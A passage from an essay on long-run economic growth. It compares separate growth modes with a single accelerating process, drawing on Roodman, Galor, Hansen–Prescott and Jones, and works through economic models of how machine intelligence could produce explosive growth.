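The firm studies leave the comparison for the whole economy largely unchanged: research has increased greatly, but growth has not sped up. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a mode's way of producing knowledge sets a fixed growth rate. Under Romer's equation, the growth rate should have kept rising with the number of researchers. Under Jones's, the growth rate is constant only while the number of researchers grows steadily, so it depends on population and schooling as well as on how people do research.

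Farming societies had less of this problem because better methods fed more people, some of whom found further improvements. Industrial societies became richer and eventually had fewer children, so they had to add researchers mainly by educating more people and moving a larger share of them into research, neither of which can continue indefinitely.

The Roots of Progress argues that an economy can still grow exponentially by putting a constant share of its output into research, because the research budget then grows with the economy. The essay concedes that research also needs people, and it cites a projection that world population will level off at about eleven billion by 2100. Poorer countries could supply many more researchers for some decades, and machines might eventually do research too. An essay from the Hoover Institution treats the rise of the engineer as a precedent for that change.

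Without such an addition, Jones's equation predicts that industrial growth will fade. In the example with $\beta = 2$, growth falls from 1.5 to 0.6 percent a year within 50 years after the number of researchers levels off. The roughly constant growth of the past two centuries would still count as a mode, but its rate would have depended on a rise in the number of researchers that could not last. Hanson's curves can't show such a slowdown because they give each mode a constant growth rate.

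## Separate modes or one accelerating process

The closest alternative to the idea of growth modes is that growth is one accelerating process. People have ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people, who have more ideas. If this loop has been running since prehistory, growth has been speeding up all along, and farming and industry are just names for two parts of the same growth curve.

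### One equation for the whole of history

Kremer derived growth of this kind from a model of population. Roodman applied a more general equation to world product:

$$\text{growth rate} = s\,y^{B}$$

Here $y$ is world product, $s$ sets the overall pace, and $B$ measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If $B = 0$, the growth rate does not depend on size, so growth is exponential. If $B = 1$, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. If $B$ is between 0 and 1, the growth rate rises with size, but less than proportionally. With $B = 0.55$, for example, doubling the economy raises its growth rate by 46 percent.

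The table follows an economy that starts out growing at 3 percent a year.

| $B$ | Growth after output doubles | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Output becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 23 years | 23 years | 23 years | never |
| 0.55 | 4.4% | 19 years | 13 years | 9 years | 61 years |
| 1 | 6.0% | 17 years | 8 years | 4 years | 33 years |

For any $B$ above zero, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

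Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that the equation leaves something out, such as the time new ideas take to spread or the limits of natural resources. In one of his simulations, the economy uses up its resources as it grows, and output shoots up, then collapses.

In an essay for Coefficient Giving, Roodman uses an example to explain why $B$ might be above zero. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Each generation, every stock grows by the amount the economy was producing. After one generation, all four stocks have doubled. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is 4. After another generation it is 36. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have gone from 1 to 2 to 4, which is ordinary exponential growth.

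### Testing the equation

Roodman added random shocks to the equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention could change later growth, and fitted it to world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. His preferred estimate of $B$ is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Other choices of data gave values from 0.43 to 0.63. Because the ancient figures are partly guesswork, he also cut the oldest ones by almost two-thirds and later ones by progressively less, which lowered $B$ only to 0.49.

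A single exponential for all of history is therefore very unlikely, but few people would defend one. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel points out that Roodman mostly tests the equation against constant growth throughout history. The more serious alternative is that growth jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution. A slow farming mode followed by a fast industrial one would also give a $B$ above zero.

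In a more useful test, Roodman fitted the model to the figures up to 1700 and simulated thousands of paths from there to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of them. One such miss could be chance, but output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though he refitted the model each time to include growth up to the previous date. If the model were right, any given three results in a row would all be that high only one time in a thousand. The last four results, from 1990 onwards, were all low. Growth seems to have sped up more abruptly in the nineteenth century than continuous acceleration predicts, and to have fallen short of the prediction since.

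In Roodman's preferred fit, output most likely becomes infinite around 2047. On a smooth curve ending then, the growth rate is $1/(B \times \text{years left})$, or about 6.5 percent in 2019 and 8.7 percent in 2026. Actual growth has mostly been between 3 and 4 percent, so the curve overshoots by even more than Hanson's CES model does. Roodman's model allows for periods of slow growth, and refitting it now would presumably give a later date.

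The equation also fits the distant past poorly. When Roodman started the series at one million BC, the fitted model gave a 98 percent chance that growth would never have taken off. He suggests that the model may be badly incomplete, or that humanity may have been lucky. If it was luck, only the lucky outcome would have left anyone to study it.

He prefers to start at 10,000 BC, partly because the older figures are so uncertain and partly because language, which he dates to 40,000–50,000 years ago, let people share ideas much faster. But language changed the knowledge process, so the leading model of a single process starts after one such change and can't be used to determine whether foraging was a separate mode.

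### Extra parameters and missing data

Roodman's main objection to Hanson's exponentials is that they come with no stated theory of error. Any curve will fit if an error term can absorb every miss, so a proper statistical model also specifies how the misses should behave. If they come in long streaks, the curve probably has the wrong shape. Hanson's largest misses last for centuries, which counts against his exponentials by this standard. But Roodman's own misses also come in streaks, high in the nineteenth century and low in recent decades.

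The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected to Garfinkel that a model with three exponentials has many more parameters than Roodman's and still fits badly after 1500, when the data are best and growth clearly kept speeding up. Garfinkel answered that if the change to industry took a few centuries, growth during the change need not look like a sum of exponentials. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also reached the Old World in this period, a one-off event that may have raised its population a great deal.

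A sudden speed-up in the world total can also come from a local surge. A region that is pulling ahead barely affects world growth while it is small, and by the time it is large it is already growing much faster than the rest. Christiano suspected that many apparent breaks arise this way. He was also unimpressed by regional radiocarbon curves that seem to show two distinct growth rates, because simulations of continuous growth with random shocks often produce similar curves.

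Garfinkel objects to both sides because he thinks nobody knows the early growth rates well enough to choose between the models. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

The population figure for AD 1 determines whether growth appears to have sped up during the farming era. The table uses Kremer's figures of 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 425 million in 1500, and changes only the AD 1 figure.

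| Population in AD 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Growth per year, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.033% | 0.088% |
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |

Kremer's population figure implies that growth sped up by about 60 percent. If the true population was 50 percent larger, growth slowed down. An error of that size is quite possible, since one population database that Roodman consulted gives an uncertainty of 75 percent either way for AD 1. Christiano accepted that Kremer's figure can't support any conclusion about acceleration.

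When Garfinkel fitted a version of the equation to population before 1700, the plausible range for $B$ was about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, and its upper end is close to Roodman's 0.55. The record before industry therefore fits a constant farming growth rate and nearly fits Roodman's steady acceleration too. Researchers have also reached different conclusions from much the same data. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses De Long's series and finds that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, which implies a $B$ near 1. Roodman's method gives 0.52 for De Long's figures from 10,000 BC onwards, and Hanson fitted much the same series with exponentials.

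Garfinkel doubts that early growth followed any neat curve. If it did not accelerate continuously, he thinks each era most likely had irregular growth below a rough ceiling, with human evolution and climate explaining most of the changes among foragers. Such eras would be real, but they wouldn't be growth modes because they would have no steady growth rate.

He still thinks a distinct break around industry is about as plausible as continuous acceleration, because energy sources, transport, education, finance, politics, attitudes to commerce and the role of research all changed. Christiano replied that so many changes make a sudden break less likely, unless something caused them to happen together. As an example of how they could be linked, Garfinkel cites the economic historian Robert Allen's account of England, in which trade raised wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines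 worth inventing, and the machines then made further research profitable.

### A slow cause with a sudden effect

*Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) presents a model in which a gradual cause produces sudden acceleration, although both sides mostly assume the acceleration would be gradual too. Parents decide how many children to have and how much to educate them. Schooling is a waste while farming methods stay the same, because children can learn all they need by watching their parents. It becomes useful when methods change quickly, since the parents' knowledge goes out of date and a child who can work out how to use something new has an advantage.

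Let $g$ be the growth rate of technology, $e$ the education of each person and $L$ the population. The core of the model is

$$g_{t+1} = g(e_t, L_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = 0 \ \text{ unless } \ g_{t+1} > \hat g.$$

Technology improves faster when the population is larger or better educated, but parents educate their children only once progress is faster than the threshold $\hat g$. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 percent a year, and every 100 million uneducated people produce progress of 0.02 percent a year. At 400 million people, progress is 0.08 percent and no parents educate their children. The population may take centuries to reach 500 million, with little visible change in the meantime. Just beyond 500 million, parents start to educate their children. Educated children speed up progress, which makes education more valuable, so growth accelerates.

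For a range of medium-sized populations, the model allows both a slow state without schooling and a fast one with it. Two societies of the same size could therefore grow at very different speeds.

The model also explains why population growth later fell. Faster progress makes parents richer, so they can afford more children, but it also gives them a reason to spend more on each child's education. At first the extra income matters more and population grows faster, but later the cost of education outweighs it and families shrink. In Western Europe, population growth accounted for two-thirds of the growth in output between 1500 and 1820, but only a fifth between 1929 and 1990.

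The timing of mass schooling fits the start of industrial growth less well. People born in England and Wales in 1801–05 had an average of 2.3 years of schooling, compared with 9.1 for those born in 1897–1906. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity began to grow in 1600, long before most of this increase. Mass schooling may have helped to sustain industrial growth, but it came too late to have started it.

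Galor (2026), in *Engines of Growth and Inequality in the Wealth of Nations*, still describes the change as a "phase transition", in which forces that had been building since the dawn of humanity crossed a threshold. He attributes differences in when countries made the transition to institutions, culture, geography and colonialism. This is plausible, but with so many local factors, the theory could explain almost any order in which countries made it.

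Roodman concedes that a model like this explains the Industrial Revolution better than his own. It also resolves part of the dispute, because a gradual cause can produce distinct eras. An abrupt speed-up then doesn't require a separate process that had been growing unnoticed since prehistory, as it does in Hanson's sum of exponentials.

In the model, feedback between population and technology brings society to the threshold, and education then changes how society produces knowledge. This can be described as one process or two modes without changing the growth figures. The model has only one threshold. It puts foragers and early farmers in the same slow regime, so it doesn't explain why farming populations grew faster than foraging ones, and it doesn't predict another threshold after industry.

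### What a further speed-up would need

If one feedback explains all of history, it is now weakest at the step from output to people, because richer societies have fewer children. This could explain why growth has stopped accelerating. Growth could accelerate again if people had another way to turn output into more research, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible one. On this view, it would be enough for machines to do much more ordinary research, without finding or sharing knowledge in a new way.

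If each mode depends on its own knowledge process, more of the same research might only keep growth from slowing. A faster mode would need a change in how knowledge is made, spread or used, and that change would be hard to predict from past growth rates. In a threshold model, which falls between these views, modestly stronger feedback could have a very large effect, but only if another threshold exists and is close.

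The evidence doesn't force a choice between separate modes and one accelerating process. *A note on historical economic growth* allows that perfect data might show a mixture, with continuous acceleration in some periods and distinct modes in others. Garfinkel concluded that there is less reason to expect an explosion in growth than people had supposed. Christiano's forecast barely changed, because he relied mostly on what was happening in technology and thought past growth supported only "maybe, maybe not" on either reading.

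## How a faster-growing sector overtakes an old economy

A faster mode has to start as a small part of a slower economy, such as a few farming villages among foragers or a few factories in a country of farms. At that size it barely affects total growth. Whether it takes over depends on how much faster it grows than the rest of the economy, and for how long.

### The arithmetic of shares

Call the output of the new sector $N$ and the output of everything else $O$. If the new sector's share of the total is $s = N/(N+O)$, total growth is the average of the two growth rates, weighted by their shares:

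$$g = s\,g_N + (1-s)\,g_O$$

Suppose the new sector produces 1 percent of output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3 percent a year. In the first year, total output grows by 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 3, or about 4 percent.

| Years after the start | New sector's share | Total growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 7% |
| 4 | 13% | 15% |
| 6 | 35% | 37% |
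| 8 | 67% | 68% |

The new sector passes 10 percent of output after 3.6 years and half after 6.9. The old sector starts out 99 times as large, so with continuous growth rates the time from 1 percent to half is

$$t = \frac{\ln 99}{g_N - g_O} \approx \frac{4.6}{g_N - g_O}.$$

How quickly the new sector grows relative to the old economy depends only on the gap between their growth rates. If the new sector doubles every year and the old economy grows 3 percent a year, their continuous rates are about 0.69 and 0.03, so the gap is 0.66.

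The same sector would have needed another seven years to grow from 0.01 percent of output to 1 percent. Over that time it would have added at most one percentage point to growth, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. An economy could therefore be seven years from a takeover with almost no sign of it in the growth figures. But almost none of the many small things that double every year for a while go on to take over.

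### Why most fast sectors slow down

Hanson attributed this to the size of the total economy, which can limit a fast-growing sector in several ways. One obvious limit is the number of workers. A sector that starts with 1 percent of the workforce and doubles its staff every year would employ everybody in under seven years.

Other inputs run out in much the same way. Suppose each dollar of new output uses 50 cents' worth of steel, power and other goods from the old economy, which can supply at most 10 percent of what it makes. The new sector then can't exceed a fifth of the old one's size. It reaches that limit after four and a half years, when total growth is 19 percent. From then on it can grow only as fast as its suppliers, and total growth drops back to 3 percent.

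If the new sector makes most of its own inputs and needs only 5 cents' worth from outside, the limit is ten times higher. But a sector that doubles every year reaches the higher limit only three and a half years later. To keep growing that fast, it has to keep reducing what it needs from the old economy or make its suppliers grow faster too.

Early farming came fairly close to producing all its own inputs. The harvest supplied the next year's seed, herds replaced themselves, and farm families raised their own workers. The main thing farmers needed but couldn't make was land.

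Demand is another limit. Statisticians weight each sector by what people spend on it, so $s$ is really a share of spending, and the example above assumed that the new sector's prices held up as its output exploded. Normally they fall. What happens to its share then depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how readily buyers replace one thing with another. If $\sigma$ is 2, a 1 percent fall in the relative price raises the relative quantity people buy by about 2 percent. The ratio of spending on the new sector to spending on the old is proportional to

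$$\left(\frac{N}{O}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}.$$

The table uses the same sector as before, with 1 percent of spending at the start and output that doubles every year.

| Elasticity of substitution | Share of spending after 7 years | Time to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 51% | 7 years |
| 2 | 9% | 14 years |
| 1 | 1% | never |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | never |

In the last row, the sector's output rises 128-fold and people end up spending almost nothing on it.

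Computers seem to have gone some way in this direction. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of American business income paid to computers rose to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computing has become cheaper faster than businesses have found new uses for it.

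### How farmers replaced foragers

Hanson estimates long-run doubling times of 224,000 years for foraging and 909 years for farming, which means their growth rates differ by only 0.076 percentage points a year. With that gap, farming would take about 6,000 years to grow from 1 percent of world output to half, although the sharper switch in Hanson's preferred fit shortens this to about 2,500. Hanson dates the crossover to around 4900 BC. Without the sharper switch, farming would have been 1 percent of the world economy by about 10,900 BC, before people are usually thought to have started farming.

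In particular regions the change was much faster. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, studied three of them with equations that ecologists use for competing species. With $H$ foragers and $F$ farmers, the model is

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \gamma_H H\left(1 - \frac{H}{K_H}\right) - \delta_H HF$$

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \gamma_F F\left(1 - \frac{F}{K_F}\right) + \eta\,\delta_H HF - \delta_F HF$$

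Each group grows at its own rate $\gamma$, and more slowly as it approaches $K$, the largest number the land can support. The terms with $\delta$ represent the people each group loses through contact with the other. Foragers might die in fights or from disease, or leave because farmers have cleared their hunting grounds. A fraction $\eta$ of the people the foragers lose take up farming. The farmers' growth rate $\gamma_F$ also includes newcomers from outside the region.

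A computer ran the model thousands of times with different values and kept the runs that best matched the radiocarbon record.

| Region | Farmers outnumber foragers after | 95% range | Foragers disappear after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 175 years | 137–213 | 341 years |
| Denmark | 458 years | 387–527 | 735 years |
| Kyushu, Japan | 417 years | 315–513 | 523 years |

These counts begin 100 years before the earliest dated trace of farming, with 13 or 14 farmers for every 100 foragers rather than one for every 100. Even from there, farmers would have needed about 2,600 years to catch up at Hanson's long-run rates. The regional takeovers were roughly 6 to 15 times as fast.

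Migration explains part of the difference, because it raises the number of farmers in a region without raising the number in the world. Early farming populations seldom grew by more than 3.5 percent a year on their own, and the estimates for Iberia and Denmark are high enough that farmers were probably still arriving from elsewhere.

The newcomers also began far below the number that the land could feed, so they could have large families without running short of food. Once the land was full, growth depended on better methods, which came much more slowly. Farming could also take a long time to reach the next region. It stopped south of Denmark in about 5200 BC and did not move north for more than a thousand years. Because of such pauses, the world as a whole can grow slowly even when each local takeover is fast.

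In Kyushu, the number of farmers grew more slowly than in the other two regions, and at first their share of the population rose mainly because the number of foragers was falling. Farming's share can rise this way without any increase in total growth.

The evidence supports the timing of the takeovers better than the explanation for their speed. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues had only 58 to 102 radiocarbon dates per region, and many combinations of birth, death and migration rates fitted them about equally well. They also limited the search to cases where farmers won in the end and grew by at least 1.5 percent a year, so the results are not evidence that farmers were bound to grow fast or to win. In Denmark, more than half of the model runs they kept still had foragers at the end of the period.

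### Factories that did not need land

Industry could take over partly because it got around the limit that farmers faced. Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, a draft of an article published in 2002, modelled an economy that can make the same good in two ways. Farms use capital $K$, labour $L$ and a fixed amount of land $T$, while factories use only capital and labour. With the numbers they chose,

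$$Y_{\text{farm}} = A_F\,K^{0.1}L^{0.6}T^{0.3}, \qquad Y_{\text{factory}} = A_S\,K^{0.4}L^{0.6}.$$

Factories may be possible for a long time before anyone can make money from them. At a wage $w$ and a rental price of capital $r$, it pays to open one only if

$$A_S > \left(\frac{r}{0.4}\right)^{0.4}\left(\frac{w}{0.6}\right)^{0.6}.$$

The right-hand side is the cost of the factory's workers and machines. In a Malthusian farming economy, better methods lead to more people rather than higher wages, so this cost stays the same. Meanwhile, factory methods improve by about 1.2 percent a year. If they begin at a quarter of the required level, they take 116 years to reach it, and nobody builds a factory until then.

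After that the change is quick. In the simulation, less than 1 percent of workers and capital are still on farms after three generations of 35 years each. Factories can expand so fast because they take over existing labour and capital instead of building up their own from a tiny base. Income per head eventually grows by 2 percent a year.

The model also correctly predicts that farmland will become less important. Hansen and Prescott found that the value of American farmland fell from 88 percent of a year's GDP in 1870 to 9 percent in 1990.

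*On the Transition to Sustained Growth* (Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke, 2025) simplifies the model by leaving out capital. People start using factories when an additional worker would produce more there than on the crowded land, so faster population growth makes the switch happen earlier. After the switch, the share of workers on farms falls at a constant rate, so the date of the switch can be calculated from the current share and its rate of decline. If 10 percent of workers are on farms and that share is falling by 3 percent a year, the switch happened about 77 years ago.

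Using data from after the Second World War, this method dates the switch to 1812 in the United Kingdom and 1875 in the United States. Economic growth was faster after those years, although the calculation used no growth figures. The dates shouldn't be taken too literally, because the model assumes that everyone farmed until the switch, whereas English people had been leaving the land for London since the mid-1500s.

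Both models assume that factory methods improve at a steady rate, even before the first factory opens, without explaining where the improvements come from. The models can therefore explain when people would adopt a faster way of producing things, but the knowledge explanation still has to account for how people learned it. Hansen and Prescott thought China might have had more useful knowledge than England in the early nineteenth century, and suggested that England may have industrialized first because of its institutions and policies.

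The assumption that farms and factories make the same good also removes the demand limit, because a factory that makes grain can replace a farm completely. Hansen and Prescott mention an earlier model in which the two sectors made different goods. That model needed special assumptions about demand for one technology to become dominant. People with plenty of cheap cloth still had to eat, so industrial growth also depended on better farming.

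### Bottlenecks and weak links

A machine could do five hours of the work in a certain ten-hour job. Even an infinitely fast machine would only cut the job to five hours, so a worker could do at most twice as many jobs. Any further speedup would have to come from shortening the other five hours.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies this reasoning to the whole economy. In its model, tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so producing more of one can't make up for a shortage of another. (Hanson used "complements" more loosely, and the fitted exponent for farming and industry would count as weak substitution here.) The slowest tasks, which economists call weak links, therefore limit total output.

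The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that sectors where productivity rises fast, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slow ones, perhaps including many services, grow as a share. Automating more tasks therefore raises the share of the economy that machines produce, but it also lowers the price of what they make, which reduces that share. In one case that Aghion and colleagues worked out, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth stays steady, and workers still earn about two-thirds of income even when machines do nearly all the tasks.

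Jones and Tonetti calculated how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some set of tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share $s$ of income, output is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

| Elasticity of substitution | All software, 2% of GDP | Half of all paid work, 33% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.7% | +14% |
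| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +240% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3 and use half of all paid work as a rough measure of everything a person could do at a computer. The resulting gain, which they round to 18 percent, is surprisingly small, but it assumes that the workers whose jobs disappear do nothing else. If those workers all moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, labour in those jobs would double and the gain would be about 48 percent. That is still a one-time gain, so it would not start a new growth mode.

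For growth to keep accelerating, machines have to take over more and more tasks, as they have in the past. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while the machines they already had kept improving, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. This estimate is shaky because it relies on ChatGPT to judge what share of tasks machines did in each decade. Based on those judgments, they estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, but if automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT judged, that gap could be as small as 0.1 points.

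The paper also simulates the future, allowing machines to automate research as well as production. If automation continues as it has in American business generally, growth rises only from 2 to 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth rises from 4.2 percent to nearly 10 percent by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If people always have to do a few percent of tasks, growth in both scenarios eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

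Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. On this view, growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects this to happen much sooner than Jones does and forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two groups differ largely because economists take bottlenecks more seriously. Both can accept the same formula but disagree about how many tasks will need people, and for how long.

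## How machine intelligence could start a new mode

A company that wants another thousand trucks can order them this week. If it wants another thousand engineers, it has to hire them away from somebody else or wait some twenty years for children to grow up and train. Most arguments that machine intelligence would start a new growth mode come down to making workers more like trucks. The full case has four premises:

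1. Labour is the main input that an economy can't increase by investing more.
2. Machines will be able to do nearly all the work that people do.
3. These machines can multiply much faster than people, and they keep getting cheaper.
4. Enough of them will do research to keep technology improving.

In most growth models, the premises about labour alone imply much faster growth. The premise about research determines whether growth settles at a faster rate or keeps accelerating.

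### Hanson's case for machine workers

About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Farming, mining, energy and construction are each a small part of a rich economy, so even a large improvement in one of them would add little to total output. Hanson therefore argued in IEEE Spectrum that the next mode would probably come from something that replaces or greatly improves human labour.

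But machines have been replacing workers for centuries without starting a new mode. Hanson explained this by picturing all tasks as a landscape, where the high ground is work that people do much better than machines and the sea is work that machines do better. As machines improve, the water rises. Machines take over the flooded tasks but also make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Mass-produced cars lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands but raised the pay of car designers and machinists. So far, the gains to other workers have mostly outweighed the losses.

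Growth could speed up if machines reach a point where a small further improvement lets them do a huge number of additional tasks. Hanson's three reasons for expecting faster growth would then apply, and none of them requires machines to be cleverer than people. He thought that building machine workers as quickly as the economy needed them could by itself double or quadruple growth. Computers would also keep getting cheaper, and they would improve faster than before because more people would be using and studying them.

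### From helping workers to replacing them

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, had already put this into a growth model. Output is

$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha}K^{\beta}M^{\gamma}, \qquad L = H + U$$

where $A$ is technology, $M$ is ordinary computers and $K$ is all other capital. Labour $L$ is the sum of human workers $H$ and machine workers $U$. While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers and $U$ is zero. Ordinary computers complement people, and wages rise with output. Once a machine worker costs less than it can earn, investors build them in large numbers, and wages then fall along with the price of computers.

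If $p$ is the rate at which computers get cheaper, the steady growth rates before and after this change are

$$g_{\text{before}} = \frac{g_A + \alpha g_H + \gamma p}{1-\beta-\gamma}, \qquad g_{\text{after}} = \frac{g_A + (\alpha+\gamma)\,p}{1-\alpha-\beta-\gamma}.$$

Human population growth, $g_H$, drops out of the second formula. Hanson used exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers, with technology improving by 1 percent a year and population growing by 1.5 percent. The first row of the table gives his result, and the second row gives the result of the same formulas when computer prices have stopped falling.

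| Price of computers | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every two years | 4.3% | 45% |
| Constant | 2.9% | 4.3% |

At 45 percent a year, output doubles every 18 months. If some jobs stayed exclusively human, and those jobs had a fifth of labour's original weight, output would double every 27 months. Nearly all of the speed-up comes from cheaper computers. Being able to build workers quickly does little by itself in this model, because Hanson cautiously assumed diminishing returns, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70 percent. If doubling the inputs doubled output, the denominator of the second formula would be zero and growth would have no steady rate.

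Conditions for machine workers in the model are Malthusian. Their numbers grow faster than output, so the wage per worker keeps falling. People could still become much richer if they kept a fixed share of the capital.

### Copying a trained mind

Besides adding labour, machine intelligence could create a new knowledge process, because trained machines can be copied, while people have to learn everything again in each generation. A surgeon trains for years, and the skill is lost when the surgeon dies. Hanson expected firms to train a few machines intensively and then copy the best of them. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds that the cost of training is then spread over a vast number of copies, unlike the cost of one person's education.

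In Henrich's model of foragers, most learners fell short of the expert they copied, and a skill decayed if there were too few learners to make up for the losses. Machine intelligence can be copied exactly, so its skills can't decay in this way. But exact copying also removes the lucky mistakes that improved foragers' arrows, so improvements have to come from training and research.

AI developers can already do this kind of copying by running the same model many times at once. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The supply of chips still limits how many copies can run. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run the equivalent of at most 100 million human workers, fewer than the American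 workforce of 165 million. This maximum is rising quickly because the total computing power of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022.

Today's systems are much worse at passing on what one copy learns. A model stores what it learned in training as a large set of numbers called weights, which normally stay fixed while the model works. An agent that discovers a better method can write it down for other agents, as a person would, but the other copies don't acquire the skill automatically, and developers have to train the model again to give it to them. BestHub's *Google Predicts AGI Could Reach ASI in as Few as 10 Years*, a summary of a Google DeepMind report, lists continual learning among the things developers may need to add to current methods.

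In 2008 Hanson thought brain emulations were the best chance of getting human-level machines within a century. An emulation would do most tasks about as well as the person whose brain it copied, so machines would take over most tasks at almost the same time. Trained models have much more uneven abilities. They can do advanced mathematics, but Erdil and Besiroglu count general-purpose robotics among the tasks that could take far longer to automate. Machines would then take over one task after another, and people would go on working alongside them for longer than they would with emulations.

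Better algorithms also make trained models cheaper, but they might not do the same for emulations. People could run an emulation without understanding how it thinks, but they would then find it hard to simplify, so its cost would depend mainly on hardware. Since 2012, better algorithms have cut the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance by about two-thirds a year. If the cost of machine labour fell that fast, Hanson's formula would give a doubling time of about six months. However, the cost of running a model may not fall as fast as the cost of training one, and a robot's body is a further expense.

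Another difference is the order of events. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* argues that if machines can't improve themselves until they are at least as smart as people, fast growth from machine workers will come first. In practice, AI developers already use their models for research, while people still do most physical work. Automation is therefore further along in research, where its effect on growth is less certain. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth in a wide range of economic models, but that automating research alone might not.

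### When growth feeds on itself

In Kremer's model of early populations, more people had more ideas, and those ideas made it possible to feed more people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this loop broke in about 1880, when richer families in developed countries began to have fewer children. Machines that can do people's work would restore the loop, because a richer economy can always build more of them. Davidson calls growth explosive if world product rises by more than 30 percent a year.

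Whether the loop speeds up depends on two numbers. Let $d$ be the percentage by which output rises when the economy has 1 percent more of everything it can build, including machine workers. Let $r$ be the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 percent. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth accelerates if

$$d + r > 1.$$

When the sum is above 1, output grows faster than the stock of machines that produced it. That stock can then grow at a higher percentage rate, which speeds up output growth again. Erdil and Besiroglu take $r$ to be about 0.32, based on work by Bloom and colleagues on whether ideas are getting harder to find.

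| $d$ | Output after machines and research both double | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 times | accelerates |
| 0.8 | 2.2 times | accelerates |
| 0.68 | 2.0 times | steady |
| 0.6 | 1.9 times | slows down |

In an economy that can build machines but not workers, $d$ is only about 0.3, so growth doesn't accelerate. If machines can replace every worker, a second factory with a second set of machine workers should produce as much as the first, and $d$ should be close to 1. Land and raw materials could lower $d$, but they would have to lower it below 0.68 to stop the acceleration.

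Erdil and Besiroglu also considered an economy in which technology never improves. Growth then depends on how much a machine worker costs and how much people save. They estimated that each machine worker would need about $15,000 of computing to match a human brain. If people saved a fifth of output, the economy would grow by about 30 percent a year. By the same formula, growth would be about 6 percent if the cost were ten times higher, which is possible because estimates of the brain's computing power vary that much, and about 150 percent if the cost were ten times lower. The growth rate in this model is constant, so such an economy would be a growth mode in the strict sense. An accelerating economy would not be one until its growth rate became steady.

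In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) asked how much work machines would have to take over for growth to become explosive. Their model treats chips, software and other technologies as separate research sectors, with progress in each helping the others. In a shorter article, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they report that it would be enough for machines to do 13 percent of the tasks in every sector.

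A rough calculation shows why the threshold is so low. Take Erdil and Besiroglu's numbers, with 0.7 as labour's exponent and people as the only input to research, and let machines do a fraction $f$ of all tasks. Growth accelerates if

$$0.3 + (0.7 + 0.32)f > 1,$$

or when $f$ is above 69 percent. Now add research on chips. Over forty years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times while the number of researchers needed doubled about four times, so 1 percent more research went with roughly 5 percent more transistors. Better chips also provide more machine researchers, who improve the chips further, and the condition becomes

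$$0.3 + \frac{1.02f}{1-5f} > 1.$$

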